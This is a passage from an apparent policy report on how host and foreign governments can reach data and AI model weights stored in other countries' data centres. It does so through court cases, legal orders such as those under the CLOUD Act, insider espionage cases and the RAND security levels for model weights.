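Timor-Leste's position was closer to that of a state renting space in a foreign data centre, because its papers were in a private office rather than an embassy. On 3 December 2013, officers of ASIO, Australia's domestic security agency, searched the Canberra office of one of Timor-Leste's legal advisers under warrants from Australia's attorney-general. They took documents and electronic data, including Timor-Leste's correspondence with its lawyers.

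Timor-Leste was in arbitration against Australia at the time over a treaty on the Timor Sea. The dispute followed allegations that Australia had spied on the Timorese cabinet during the treaty negotiations, according to the ILA Reporter's *Timor-Leste withdraws ICJ proceedings against Australia* (2015). Australia had therefore seized papers that probably contained its opponent's strategy, and it could do so because the papers were in Australia.

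Timor-Leste went to the ICJ two weeks later. It claimed that its state papers were inviolable wherever they were, and Australia replied that no such general rule existed. The ICJ's *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), an order issued on 3 March, did not settle the point at this early stage and relied on a narrower right. The judges found it plausible that, because states are legally equal, a state arbitrating or negotiating with another has a right to prepare its case and talk to its lawyers without interference from the other side. LSJ's *Timor-Leste v Australia*, an article in an Australian law journal, concludes that the court seems to have accepted this right to confidential advice, but that it is less clear whether international law makes an exception for national security.

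Australia's attorney-general had already promised not to learn the contents of the material, and to keep them from anyone working on the arbitration or on negotiations over the Timor Sea. But he reserved the right to use the material for national security. The judges thought this exception left a real risk, because information that officials read for one purpose could reach other people. They warned that a breach of confidentiality "may not be capable of remedy or reparation".

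By 12 votes to 4, the judges ordered Australia to keep the material and any copies under seal, and to make sure that nobody used the contents against Timor-Leste while the case lasted. By 15 votes to 1, they also ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Timor-Leste had also asked for the court itself to hold the material and for a list of everyone who had learned what was in it, but the order left the material with Australia and required no list.

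ASIO had held the material for 20 days before the attorney-general told it to keep everything sealed. Australia's lawyer assured the court that the agency had not inspected any of the documents, but Timor-Leste said that Australia had admitted to briefly inspecting some papers during the search. The court presumed that Australia would keep its promises, as is normal between states, and Timor-Leste had no means of checking.

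Australia returned the material on 12 May 2015, more than 17 months after the seizure. The terms of the return also covered "any copies thereof", according to the ICJ order that closed the case, *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2015). Timor-Leste withdrew its suit and described the return as an implicit admission that Australia had violated Timor-Leste's rights. Australia rejected that conclusion, according to the ICJ's press release. The judges never ruled on whether the seizure was lawful.

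The law worked fairly well here. Australia kept the papers sealed on the court's order and eventually returned them. But this was possible because Australia had seized the papers openly and admitted having them, and because both states had already accepted the court's jurisdiction, Timor-Leste only 14 months before the search. A guest state whose host has not accepted the court's jurisdiction would need another way to bring a claim, such as the arbitration clause in the Estonian treaty.

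### A stolen embassy cable in a British court

In *Bancoult (No 3)*, the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether an embassy document keeps its protection after it leaks. The claimant chaired a group representing people whom Britain had removed from the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, in the early 1970s. In 2010 Britain created a marine reserve around the islands and banned commercial fishing there. The claimant argued that the reserve's real purpose was to make it impracticable for the islanders to return.

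His main evidence was a cable that the US embassy in London had apparently sent in May 2009, reporting a conversation with British officials. WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, obtained the cable, and two newspapers printed it. The British government objected that it belonged to the embassy's inviolable archives and that a British court could not use it.

The judges accepted much of the government's account of the law. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018), Lord Mance held that an embassy's archives include computer disks and that copies of archive documents are also inviolable. He also endorsed the view that host authorities who obtain lost or stolen archives must return them and may not use them. The host country's courts should normally refuse to admit them as evidence.

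The cable was still admissible, for two reasons. It had probably leaked from Washington or another place that received it, where copies belonged to the US government as a whole and not to the London embassy's archive. It was also so widely available that it was no longer confidential. The ruling did not help the islanders, because five of the seven judges thought that admitting the cable could not have changed the outcome.

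The first reason matters to a guest state that relies on the Vienna Convention. Lord Sumption held that a document is part of an embassy's archives if the embassy's staff control it, either directly or through the terms on which they passed it to another part of their government. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the document's origin and subject do not matter. An embassy that stores files with a cloud company would therefore be wise to put its continuing control in writing. But the case did not involve a cloud company, so it is uncertain how far the test would extend to one.

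The second reason could reward theft, since publishing a secret widely enough can end its protection. The judges limited this risk a little. Lord Mance said the result depends on the circumstances and noted that the claimant was not responsible for the leak. A government that arranged the leak itself would probably find it harder to rely on the ruling.

In an older case, from 1946, a Canadian court convicted a man named Rose of passing secrets to the Soviet embassy. It relied on documents that a defecting insider had stolen from the embassy's archive, and reasoned that diplomatic immunity gives way to a state's right of self-preservation. Lord Mance called the decision controversial and did not rely on it, but a host state that obtained a guest's files through a disloyal employee might still cite it.

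A rule against using stolen archives in court mainly restrains prosecutors. An intelligence agency can read the files to learn a guest state's negotiating position without using them in court.

### Commercial servers

Ordinary companies have no immunity, so police need only a lawful basis for a seizure and access to the machine. In October 2004, the American hosting company Rackspace took offline two London servers used by Indymedia, a network of activist news sites, after receiving an American subpoena that originated in a request from Italy. About 20 websites went down, and the servers came back within about a week. Court papers that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, got unsealed in 2005 showed that the subpoena asked only for certain log files, but Rackspace had handed over far more. The British government said that no British law enforcement agency had been involved,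 although the servers were in Britain.

Two other cases involve virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN routes customers' traffic through its own servers, so websites receive the server's address instead of the customer's. A VPN server that keeps records can therefore reveal a great deal about customers.

Turkish investigators seized a server used by ExpressVPN, hoping for records that would help them investigate the murder of Russia's ambassador in Ankara in December 2016. The seizure became widely known a year later. They found no logs or other useful data on the machine, according to *Windscribe VPN security breach*, an article on the privacy website CyberInsider. ExpressVPN later changed its servers to run entirely in working memory, without hard drives, so that their contents disappear when the power goes off.

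On 24 June 2021, two servers in Ukraine used by Windscribe, a Canadian VPN company, went offline. The hosting provider told Windscribe that the authorities had seized them for an investigation, according to AIN.UA's *Ukrainian authorities seize Windscribe VPN servers* (2021). The disks were not encrypted and held a private key, the secret that a server uses to prove its identity. Anyone who had the key could have impersonated a Windscribe server and read traffic passing through the false one, according to TechRadar's *Windscribe VPN servers seized by authorities were not encrypted*. Customers who had never connected to the seized servers could therefore also have been exposed.

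The practical danger was smaller than this suggests. Server Security's *VPN servers seized by Ukrainian authorities weren't encrypted* (2021), a repost of an Ars Technica article, quotes the conditions Windscribe said an attack would require. Among other things, the customer had to be connecting without Windscribe's own app, and the attacker had to be able to tamper with the lookups that turn a server's name into a network address. Even then, the attacker could not have read web pages that had their own encryption.

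Traffic recorded before the seizure was also safe because Windscribe used forward secrecy, which gives each session temporary keys that cannot be reconstructed from the server's long-term key. AIN.UA found no proof that Ukraine had intercepted anything. Windscribe's founder, Yegor Sak, said no user data had been at risk but admitted that "security measures that should have been in place were not", according to IAPP's *VPN supplier caught without encryption* (2021).

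Neither company could keep the police away from its machines, but the damage differed because of what was on them. The Ukrainian authorities got a usable key along with the hardware, while the Turkish investigators apparently got only hardware. Much of this evidence comes from the companies and trade websites, but Windscribe's admission is probably reliable because it was against the company's own interest.

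An AI server has to store more data than a good VPN server. State A, in the earlier example, could delete citizens' prompts after answering them and keep its other passwords and keys off the machine. But the service needs the model weights on the machine, along with any case files the model looks up. If A leaves them unencrypted, whoever takes the disks gets both.

### How far the law deters

A sceptic could conclude from these cases that law is worthless without physical control, because the law did not prevent entry by any of the three governments in the ICJ cases, and the remedies that followed were slow.

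| Case | Response of the ICJ | What the owner got back |
|---|---|---|
| US embassy, Tehran | Interim order after 41 days, judgment after 202 | Hostages after 444 days; the building is a museum and the documents are in print |
| Mexican embassy, Quito | Refused emergency measures after 48 days; no reported judgment after two and a half years | A written promise to protect the embassy from then on |
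| Timor-Leste's papers, Canberra | Interim order after 90 days; no judgment | The papers, after 525 days |

But these cases are well known because they are exceptional. Thousands of embassies operate without being stormed, often in countries whose governments dislike them and would like to read their files. In the Tehran case, the International Court of Justice noted that nations "of all creeds and cultures" had observed reciprocal obligations to protect envoys throughout history. Even revolutionary Iran cleared intruders from other missions during the same months.

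Governments comply partly because breaches have consequences. The United States stopped buying Iranian oil eight days after the embassy seizure, and two days later it blocked Iranian state assets, including deposits in foreign branches of American banks. In December it restricted the staff of Iran's embassy in Washington, and in April 1980 it broke off relations and banned exports. The frozen assets gave Iran a reason to negotiate. Mexico broke off relations with Ecuador, and Australia had to defend its search before the ICJ.

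Some guests can apply these pressures more easily than others. Few guest states could freeze enough of a host's money to worry it, and a small state that depends on the host for security or trade might not even complain loudly. Companies are in a weaker position still, because only states can bring cases before the ICJ, so a company would have to persuade its own government to take up the dispute.

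Deterrence also weakens when the host badly wants something it could gain by entering the site. Iran's leaders used the US embassy to press for the Shah's return, and Ecuador wanted to arrest a man sheltering in Mexico's embassy. A guest state should therefore consider what its host might one day want from the servers. For example, if A's officials use a model hosted in B to draft their arguments in a maritime border dispute with B, even a friendly host has a specific reason to read them.

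On this evidence, the sceptic is wrong about most host states most of the time, but the argument is much stronger when the state can get what it wants without an open raid.

### Why copying is different from seizing a building

When a state seizes an embassy, the seizure becomes public within hours. The breach continues for as long as the state holds the building, so the other side can keep adding pressure, and the state can end the breach by leaving. By contrast, a host state may finish copying a disk before anyone complains. If the owner ever learns of it, the host can delete its copy or claim to have done so, but the owner cannot reliably check, and officials who have read the data will still know what they read.

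Suppose that a secret copy is worth G to the host, that the host would lose L if caught, and that the guest has a probability p of finding out. The host has reason to hold back if p × L is greater than G. When police storm an embassy, p is close to 1, so L only has to exceed G. If the guest would discover just one copying operation in 20, L has to be more than 20 times G. Governments do not calculate this neatly, but they take more risks when they expect to remain undetected.

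A treaty mainly increases what the host stands to lose if it is caught accessing the servers, because it would break a formal promise and damage its reputation. It does little to increase the chance of detection, which depends on logs, inspections and whether the guest has its own people on site. Encryption reduces what the host gains from access, since it has little use for a copy it cannot read.

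Timor-Leste's dispute with Australia also shows how long covert access can stay hidden. The alleged bugging of the Timorese cabinet took place around 2004, but Timor-Leste began its arbitration only in 2013, after a former Australian intelligence officer came forward. Without an insider's disclosure, it might never have had a case. The seizure of the papers in Canberra, by contrast, reached the ICJ in two weeks because the officers acted openly, with a warrant.

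Proof is a further obstacle. In 1980 the judges gave no weight to Iran's allegations of American spying, partly because Iran had supplied no evidence. A guest state that accused its host of secretly copying a disk would also need evidence, which would probably be in the host's data centre.

A court order can still limit the harm if it comes quickly enough. Timor-Leste's legal strategy was most sensitive before the arbitration hearings, which were due to begin in September 2014, and the order to keep the papers sealed came six months earlier. Model weights may also lose much of their value within a year or two, as better models appear, so even a temporary ban on using them could be useful. Disclosure of medical and tax records, however, can harm many of the people in them for the rest of their lives.

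## Orders served on the operator

A state that wants the data on a server can often order a company to hand it over instead of entering the building. To do this, the state needs some hold on the company, such as employees it can arrest, assets it can seize or a licence it can withdraw. The host state nearly always has such a hold, and so does the operator's home state, through what *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* calls a "jurisdictional hook". Any country where the company has an office may have one too.

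### From order to disclosure

In a criminal investigation, the police or a prosecutor normally ask a judge for an order that names an account and the evidence it is likely to contain. Intelligence agencies often work under broader legal powers, and courts may review their general procedures instead of each request. The order then goes to the company's lawyers, who can refuse informal requests and send back an order that comes from the wrong authority or is too vague to carry out. They can also ask the authority to approach the customer directly, or contest the order in court.

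Companies seem to refuse few demands from countries where they do business. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud told French legislators under oath in May 2026 that Google receives nearly 15,000 requests a year in France and answers 80% of them. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), the official record, he attributed the rest to content that no longer existed, closed accounts and badly worded requests, and did not mention any that Google had refused on principle.

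If a company loses its appeals and still refuses to comply with an order, the courts can punish it, and a conflict with foreign law may not excuse it. In 2019 an American appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had withheld records in an investigation into North Korean sanctions evasion. The banks argued that Chinese law forbade them to give the records directly to American investigators. The records were in China, but the banks had branches or accounts in the United States that American courts could act against.

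A company that obeys an order can hand over only what it has. If the customer encrypted the files and kept the keys, the authority gets files it cannot read. Geraud de Lescazes said that Google answers judges' requests even when the material is unusable.

The customer may never learn of an order. The US CLOUD Act does not require providers to tell customers about a demand, as noted by Civo, a British cloud company that competes with the American providers and is quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing (2026). American courts can also forbid a provider to tell the customer.

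### Host-state pressure in China and Russia

iCloud stores Apple customers' backups, photos and files. Until 2018 Apple kept the encryption keys for Chinese iCloud accounts in the United States. American law generally bars American providers from giving the contents of accounts to foreign authorities, so Chinese police had to go through American legal channels. According to Apple, new Chinese laws then required a Chinese company to run cloud services for Chinese customers and keep their data in China. On 28 February 2018 Apple transferred the accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the provincial government of Guizhou, and moved the keys to China.

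Apple said it still controlled the keys and had created no backdoor. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the Guizhou company had become the legal owner of the data, so the authorities could send their demands to that company instead of to Apple. In the three years before the law changed, Apple did not give Chinese authorities the contents of any iCloud account. In the next three years, it did so in nine cases. The newspaper's documents did not show that the government had obtained data in any other way, but the transfer had put the data, the keys and the company answering the orders under one government's jurisdiction.

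Russia put pressure on individuals. Before the parliamentary election of September 2021, it demanded that Apple and Google remove an app in which the movement of jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny recommended candidates. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that men whom Google believed to be FSB agents went to the home of its most senior executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to get the app removed or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the men found her there. Within hours, both companies had removed the app from their stores.

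A threat like this skips the stages at which a company could contest an order. It also didn't matter whether the executive could remove the app herself, because her colleagues abroad could, and they wanted her to be safe. An operator therefore cannot fully solve the problem by giving its local staff no access to customers' data. Russia had passed a law that July requiring large foreign internet companies to open local offices, which made it easier to repeat the method. (An employee whom a state recruits in secret is a different problem, because the employer does not know.)

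### Microsoft's emails in Dublin and the CLOUD Act

The best-known dispute over a home state's orders to an operator began in December 2013, when a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the United States but refused to provide the emails, which were in its data centre in Dublin.

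The US government argued that no search would take place in Ireland, since Microsoft's employees could retrieve the emails from the United States. Microsoft replied that the invasion of privacy would take place where the emails were, and that investigators should ask Ireland for help under the two countries' legal assistance treaty. Two judges in New York agreed with the government, but in July 2016 an appeals court sided with Microsoft. It found no sign that Congress had meant warrants under the Stored Communications Act of 1986 to cover data abroad.

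Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. The CLOUD Act, signed on 23 March 2018, requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and in April the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot without deciding which side was right.

According to a summary by the Assemblée nationale, the Act covers companies incorporated in the United States, all companies they control, and the American subsidiaries of foreign companies. An American provider therefore cannot avoid the Act by putting a customer's data in a European subsidiary. Investigators still need a warrant or a judge's authorisation.

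The Act gives a provider 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand for the contents of an account. To do so, the provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies only if it has a data-access agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers similar rights to object. Britain and Australia signed the first two agreements.

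The court then conducts a comity analysis, weighing the interests of both countries, the penalties the provider might face abroad, the customer's connections to the United States, the importance of the evidence and whether investigators could get it another way. It can order disclosure even if it finds that this would break the foreign law. While the court decides, the provider must preserve the data but does not normally have to hand it over.

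If the foreign government has no such agreement, the provider can ask for the older, judge-made form of comity. American courts applied that form to the Chinese banks and still fined them.

### Sworn answers in Paris

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate committee questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, about data that Microsoft handles for UGAP, the purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public services. Senators asked whether he could guarantee under oath that the data would never go to the US government without French consent. According to Heise's *Not sovereign*, he could not, but he added that it had never happened. ActuIA quotes him as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

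Carniaux was describing the position of any company that receives a valid order from its home government, though critics of American cloud companies often cite his answer as a damaging admission. His answer is evidence of what the law requires, but not of how often companies receive such orders.

The National Assembly's committee of inquiry pressed Microsoft, Google and Amazon on both points in May 2026. Its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether they would have to hand over French data once a judge had approved the demand and every appeal had failed. Google said it obeys judges. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, stressed the company's contractual promise to contest demands in court and offered a more detailed written answer. Arnaud David of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, called the question hypothetical and said a company can provide only the data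 it can technically reach. Chatelain took the lack of a plain answer as a yes.

The companies' figures suggest that these disclosures are rare. De Bilbao said that Microsoft had never handed over data from a European public administration, and had one case involving a private company in the past three years. David said that no request, including secret ones, had led Amazon to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States.

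The committee's chairman, Philippe Latombe, asked how a company could publish exact counts of demands it had to keep secret. He had asked specifically about section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which American agencies have compelled providers to help them collect foreigners' communications. Google answered that American law bars it from giving details, so its transparency report contains only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. The companies' assurances are therefore better evidence about criminal warrants than about intelligence collection, which probably worries a guest state more.

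### Britain's notices to Apple

Britain demanded that Apple change how it stores data. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to build or keep the means to comply with lawful demands. CADE's *Apple challenges UK order on access to encrypted iCloud data* explains that the notice does not itself authorise access to anyone's account. Officials need separate authority, such as a warrant, to obtain a particular customer's data.

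Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection setting keeps the encryption keys to most iCloud data on customers' own devices, so Apple cannot read those customers' backups, photos or notes, even if a court orders it to. Without the setting, Apple holds the keys and can answer legal demands, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*.

In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a notice that would have required it to keep a way of reading the encrypted data. Computer Weekly reported that the notice covered everything customers stored on iCloud, including data outside the optional setting. Its source was a tribunal document based on "assumed facts", which let the lawyers argue about the notice without confirming that it existed. The notice applied worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*.

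Apple stopped offering the setting to new British customers in February 2025 and told existing ones that they would have to turn it off. Customers elsewhere kept it. Apple says it has never built a backdoor and never will. Even so, the withdrawal gave the British authorities much of the access they wanted to British customers' data, because Apple now holds encryption keys that those customers could previously have kept to themselves.

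American politicians objected to the effect on Americans. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued another order in September, this time aimed at British users. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, recount these reports in their judgment on whether the notice could stay secret. The tribunal had dismissed Apple's original claim because circumstances had changed. Apple filed a new one in July 2026.

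The government at first wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's claim secret. The tribunal rejected that in April 2025, but the Home Office still refused to confirm or deny that the notice existed. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the information regulator, the ICO, upheld the Home Office's refusal to answer a freedom-of-information request. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice-president but had forbidden it to discuss the matter in more detail with Congress.

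On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, and found that the government had not shown that confirming this would damage national security, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. The tribunal has yet to decide whether the notice is lawful and how much of it to publish. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* (2026), Apple will argue, among other things, that Britain is not allowed to order the interception of communications abroad or dictate which security features a company offers.

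A similar notice to the operator of an AI service could require it to keep prompts that it would otherwise delete, or to install an update that copies them. No such notice is on public record, but the recipient would probably have to keep it secret. In the running example, even if state A had inspected the system carefully before signing the contract, it might not know that the operator had since changed it.

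### Sanctions and the prosecutor's email

A government can also use its power over a company to stop a service. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. Under the sanctions, American companies that provide him with services risk fines and prison sentences. Khan then lost access to his Microsoft email account, and the Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled it.

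Microsoft gives a different account. Its spokesperson said the company had been in contact with the ICC throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. The statement confirms that Khan lost the service but does not specify who disconnected him. The ICC may have done it after talking to Microsoft, or Microsoft may have cut off Khan while continuing to serve the rest of the court.

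Either way, no published order directed Microsoft to close the account. The general ban was apparently enough, because a company facing possible criminal penalties has good reason to interpret a ban broadly. By July 2026 the United States had sanctioned 11 ICC officials, including eight judges, according to the House of Lords Library. One of the judges, Kimberly Prost of Canada, had reportedly lost her Google and Amazon accounts.

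These measures affected individuals. Switching off a government's cloud would be a much larger step, and Matthias Bauer, of the European Centre for International Political Economy, is "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would do that to Europe or Britain. But the United States has also restricted access to AI models. In 2026 it temporarily placed export controls on two models made by Anthropic, an American company, citing national security. A guest state that rents a model as well as the machines could lose access to either.

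### When B and C give contradictory orders

Suppose A has now signed a treaty with B that protects A's part of the hall and everything stored there, as Estonia did with Luxembourg. A court in C orders the operator to hand over A's case files and a month of citizens' prompts. B's law makes it a crime to take them.

The treaty does not bind C because C is not a party to it. A might claim the immunity that states generally have in other countries' courts, but C's order is addressed to the company. In 2014 the US Supreme Court let a creditor of Argentina demand records about Argentina's assets from two banks, because the American statute on state immunity did not forbid it. Those were bank records, not a government's own files, so a court might be more cautious with A's files. The Vienna Convention would protect the papers of A's embassy in C, but probably not these files.

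If C is the United States, the company could challenge the order under the CLOUD Act only if B is a qualifying government. Otherwise it would have to rely on the older comity test.

The outcome may depend less on the law than on who can carry out the order. Most of the operator's engineers work in C, and one with the right account could copy the files overnight. B might not find out until much later, if at all. If it did, it could fine the operator or prosecute its staff in B, so the operator has to judge which government is more likely to catch it disobeying and which would punish it more.

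The positions reverse if B breaks the treaty and orders technicians in the data hall to remove disks, while C forbids the company to disclose anything. C can threaten the company but cannot stop B from arresting the technicians.

Few of the safeguards that A could buy would change both outcomes.

| Safeguard | Order from B | Order from C |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty between A and B | B may not lawfully make it | No effect |
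| Moving the servers to another host state | The new host can make it instead | No effect |
| Contractual promise to contest orders and notify A | Delay, and sometimes a narrower order | The same, unless C forbids notice |
| Local subsidiary of C's company | Goes to the subsidiary | Goes to the parent, which controls the subsidiary |
| Operator that C's companies neither own nor run | No effect | C loses its direct hold on the data, but can still stop supplies |
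| Only A holds the keys to stored files | Yields unreadable files | Yields unreadable files |
| Deleting prompts after use | Yields only what remains | Yields only what remains |

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, launched in January 2026, is an example of an operator's separate local business. European staff run it from within the EU, and it is physically separate from Amazon's other data centres. But on the National Assembly's reading, the CLOUD Act covers it if Amazon controls it. Amazon's protection against an American order would then depend mainly on its claim that its staff cannot reach customers' data.

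Bleu, a French cloud that runs on Microsoft technology, makes a larger change. Orange and Capgemini set it up, and de Bilbao told the committee that Microsoft has no shares in it and no operational control. Microsoft should therefore be unable to hand over Bleu's customer data under an American order, although an order to stop supplying software could still disrupt Bleu.

Keeping the keys in A protects stored files against both B and C. De Bilbao accepted that Microsoft cannot produce readable data if the keys are in the customer's own vault. But A's model has to process prompts in readable form, so an order to capture them during processing would get around the keys. The keys also do not help if C forbids the company to serve A.

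## Insiders and the controls on them

A host state can approach someone who already works on the machines, which avoids the lawyers and the record that an order to the company would involve. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the US cybersecurity agency's definition of insider risk, which covers a person's understanding of an organisation as well as their authorised access to it. A former guard who remembers how the night shift works can therefore still be a risk.

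### Who can reach the machines

A state can recruit an insider with money or an appeal to loyalty, coerce one with threats, or place its own officer in the job. All three are easier for the host state than for a foreign one. Host governments commonly license security firms, issue work permits to foreign technicians and keep the criminal records that employers check. The host's police can also reach the families of local staff.

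Many data centres offer tenants a service called "remote hands", which provides technicians by the hour for jobs such as restarting a server or replacing a cable. These technicians are one of the six groups of insiders that matter most.

| Who | What they can reach | What the host state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Doors, visitor records and camera screens, but rarely the software | Place officers in the security firm, or threaten its licence |
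| Facility technicians | Power, cooling and cabling, and sometimes the data hall | Threaten work permits, or recruit through the local utility |
| Remote hands | The inside of a tenant's own servers | Recruit or place short-term contractors |
| Vendors' repair engineers | Failed parts, replacement parts and diagnostic tools | Recruit the vendor's local subcontractor, or delay visas until a local engineer gets the job |
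| Cloud administrators | Whatever their accounts allow, from any country | Coerce those who live in the host state; try to recruit the rest, as any foreign state might |
| Neighbouring tenants | Shared corridors, cooling and network rooms | Rent space through a front company |

Neighbouring tenants aren't strictly insiders, because they have authorised access to the building but not to the guest's machines.

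Remote hands are probably the hardest group for a guest state to manage. In the running example, State A might send its own engineers to B a few times a year, while the operator's contractors open A's servers the rest of the time. A cloud administrator can do more damage, since one privileged account may reach every server at once. However, administrators' commands normally pass through systems that record them, while nothing automatically records a contractor's physical work on a server.

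Facility technicians mainly threaten the service's availability, although some could also remove hardware. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) contrasts Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which are portable enough to smuggle, with the much larger Cerebras WSE-3, which is harder to steal.

### Cases at Twitter, Google and Microsoft

The Twitter case is an example of a state recruiting insiders. According to the US Department of Justice, people working for the Saudi government cultivated two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015. Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer. They looked up the email addresses, phone numbers and other private details of users who interested the Saudi government, including its critics. Prosecutors said that Alzabarah accessed the data of more than 6,000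 users. Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $200,000.

Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, the day after Twitter's managers confronted him, and has not stood trial. A jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. Abouammo appealed as far as the Supreme Court.

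Alzabarah had to leave the United States to escape prosecution, but an insider who helped state B from a data hall in B could stay at home, because the prosecutors there would work for the government that recruited him.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent about a year from May 2022 uploading company files to his personal Google Cloud account while he was building a career in China. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), the files included designs for Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. Published accounts do not list model weights among them.

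In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding "knew or intended" that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day short of 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

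Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting his company, an intern used Ding's Google badge several times to make it look as if Ding was at work. The door records correctly showed where the badge was, but anyone relying on them to locate Ding would have been wrong.

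In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that Microsoft engineers in China were helping to maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. The engineers had no direct access and instead gave instructions to "digital escorts", American staff with security clearances, who entered the commands. Many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful, though no theft is publicly known to have resulted. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days, and in August the defence secretary announced an audit of the programme.

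None of these people needed to enter a data hall. The Twitter employees and Ding used accounts their employers had given them, and the engineers in China had someone on another continent type their commands. This suggests that A should worry about administrators at least as much as about the people in the building. But the pattern may also reflect what investigators can find, since software usually records who opened a file, while hardware tampering may leave no record.

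### RAND's five security levels

Laboratories and governments often discuss these threats using a scale that RAND (2024), an American research organisation, introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and grouped attackers by their skill and resources. Each security level (SL) describes a site that could probably stop a certain class of attacker:

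- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable states.
- SL5: those states' top-priority operations.

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that works with AI companies. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an operation in the last category to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, backed by a state's existing infrastructure.

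RAND's scale places insiders at SL3, but an insider with a state's money and technical help is a more serious threat and probably belongs at SL4 or SL5. RAND designed the scale for the theft of model weights, and its study did not cover tampering or interruptions of service. A building could therefore reach a high level even if the host state could cut off its electricity at any time.

The laboratories do not publish their levels. In a talk in May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few very advanced ones might have begun on SL4, and that some were well below this (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). A report by the consultancy Gladstone AI the same year found neither AI laboratories nor existing data centres secure enough to stop a capable state from stealing weights, according to TIME's *Every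 AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Both assessments come from people who want much more spending on security, and Thiergart's is now well over a year old.

Most of the public work since then has been on standards. Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026 and aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, reviews threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security. A NIST workshop in July 2026 also included a talk on a RAND standard for SL3.

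A guest state would be unwise to judge its host only by the quality of the host's hackers. A small host state may have no hackers in the SL4 class, but it controls the streets around the building, the utilities and the permits of the people inside, all of which a foreign intelligence service might need years to penetrate.

### Neighbours in a shared hall

Shah and Feldman warned in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (September 2026) that colocation makes spying easier. Shah is a former national security official at the US Department of Commerce, and Feldman is a law student who used to work on AI for the US government.

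Shah and Feldman begin with the shortage of data centre space in Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese companies are both looking for capacity and vacancies have been close to zero for three years. Landlords rarely disclose who else rents space on the same floor. An American AI company could therefore end up one rack away from a Chinese tenant that Chinese law obliges to help the intelligence services. Servers also need constant maintenance, often by local contractors on short contracts. Shah and Feldman argue that a tenant or technician who is regularly in the building could get past key cards and cameras to plant a device or swap a component. Flaws in shared software, chips and cooling controls add a digital risk.

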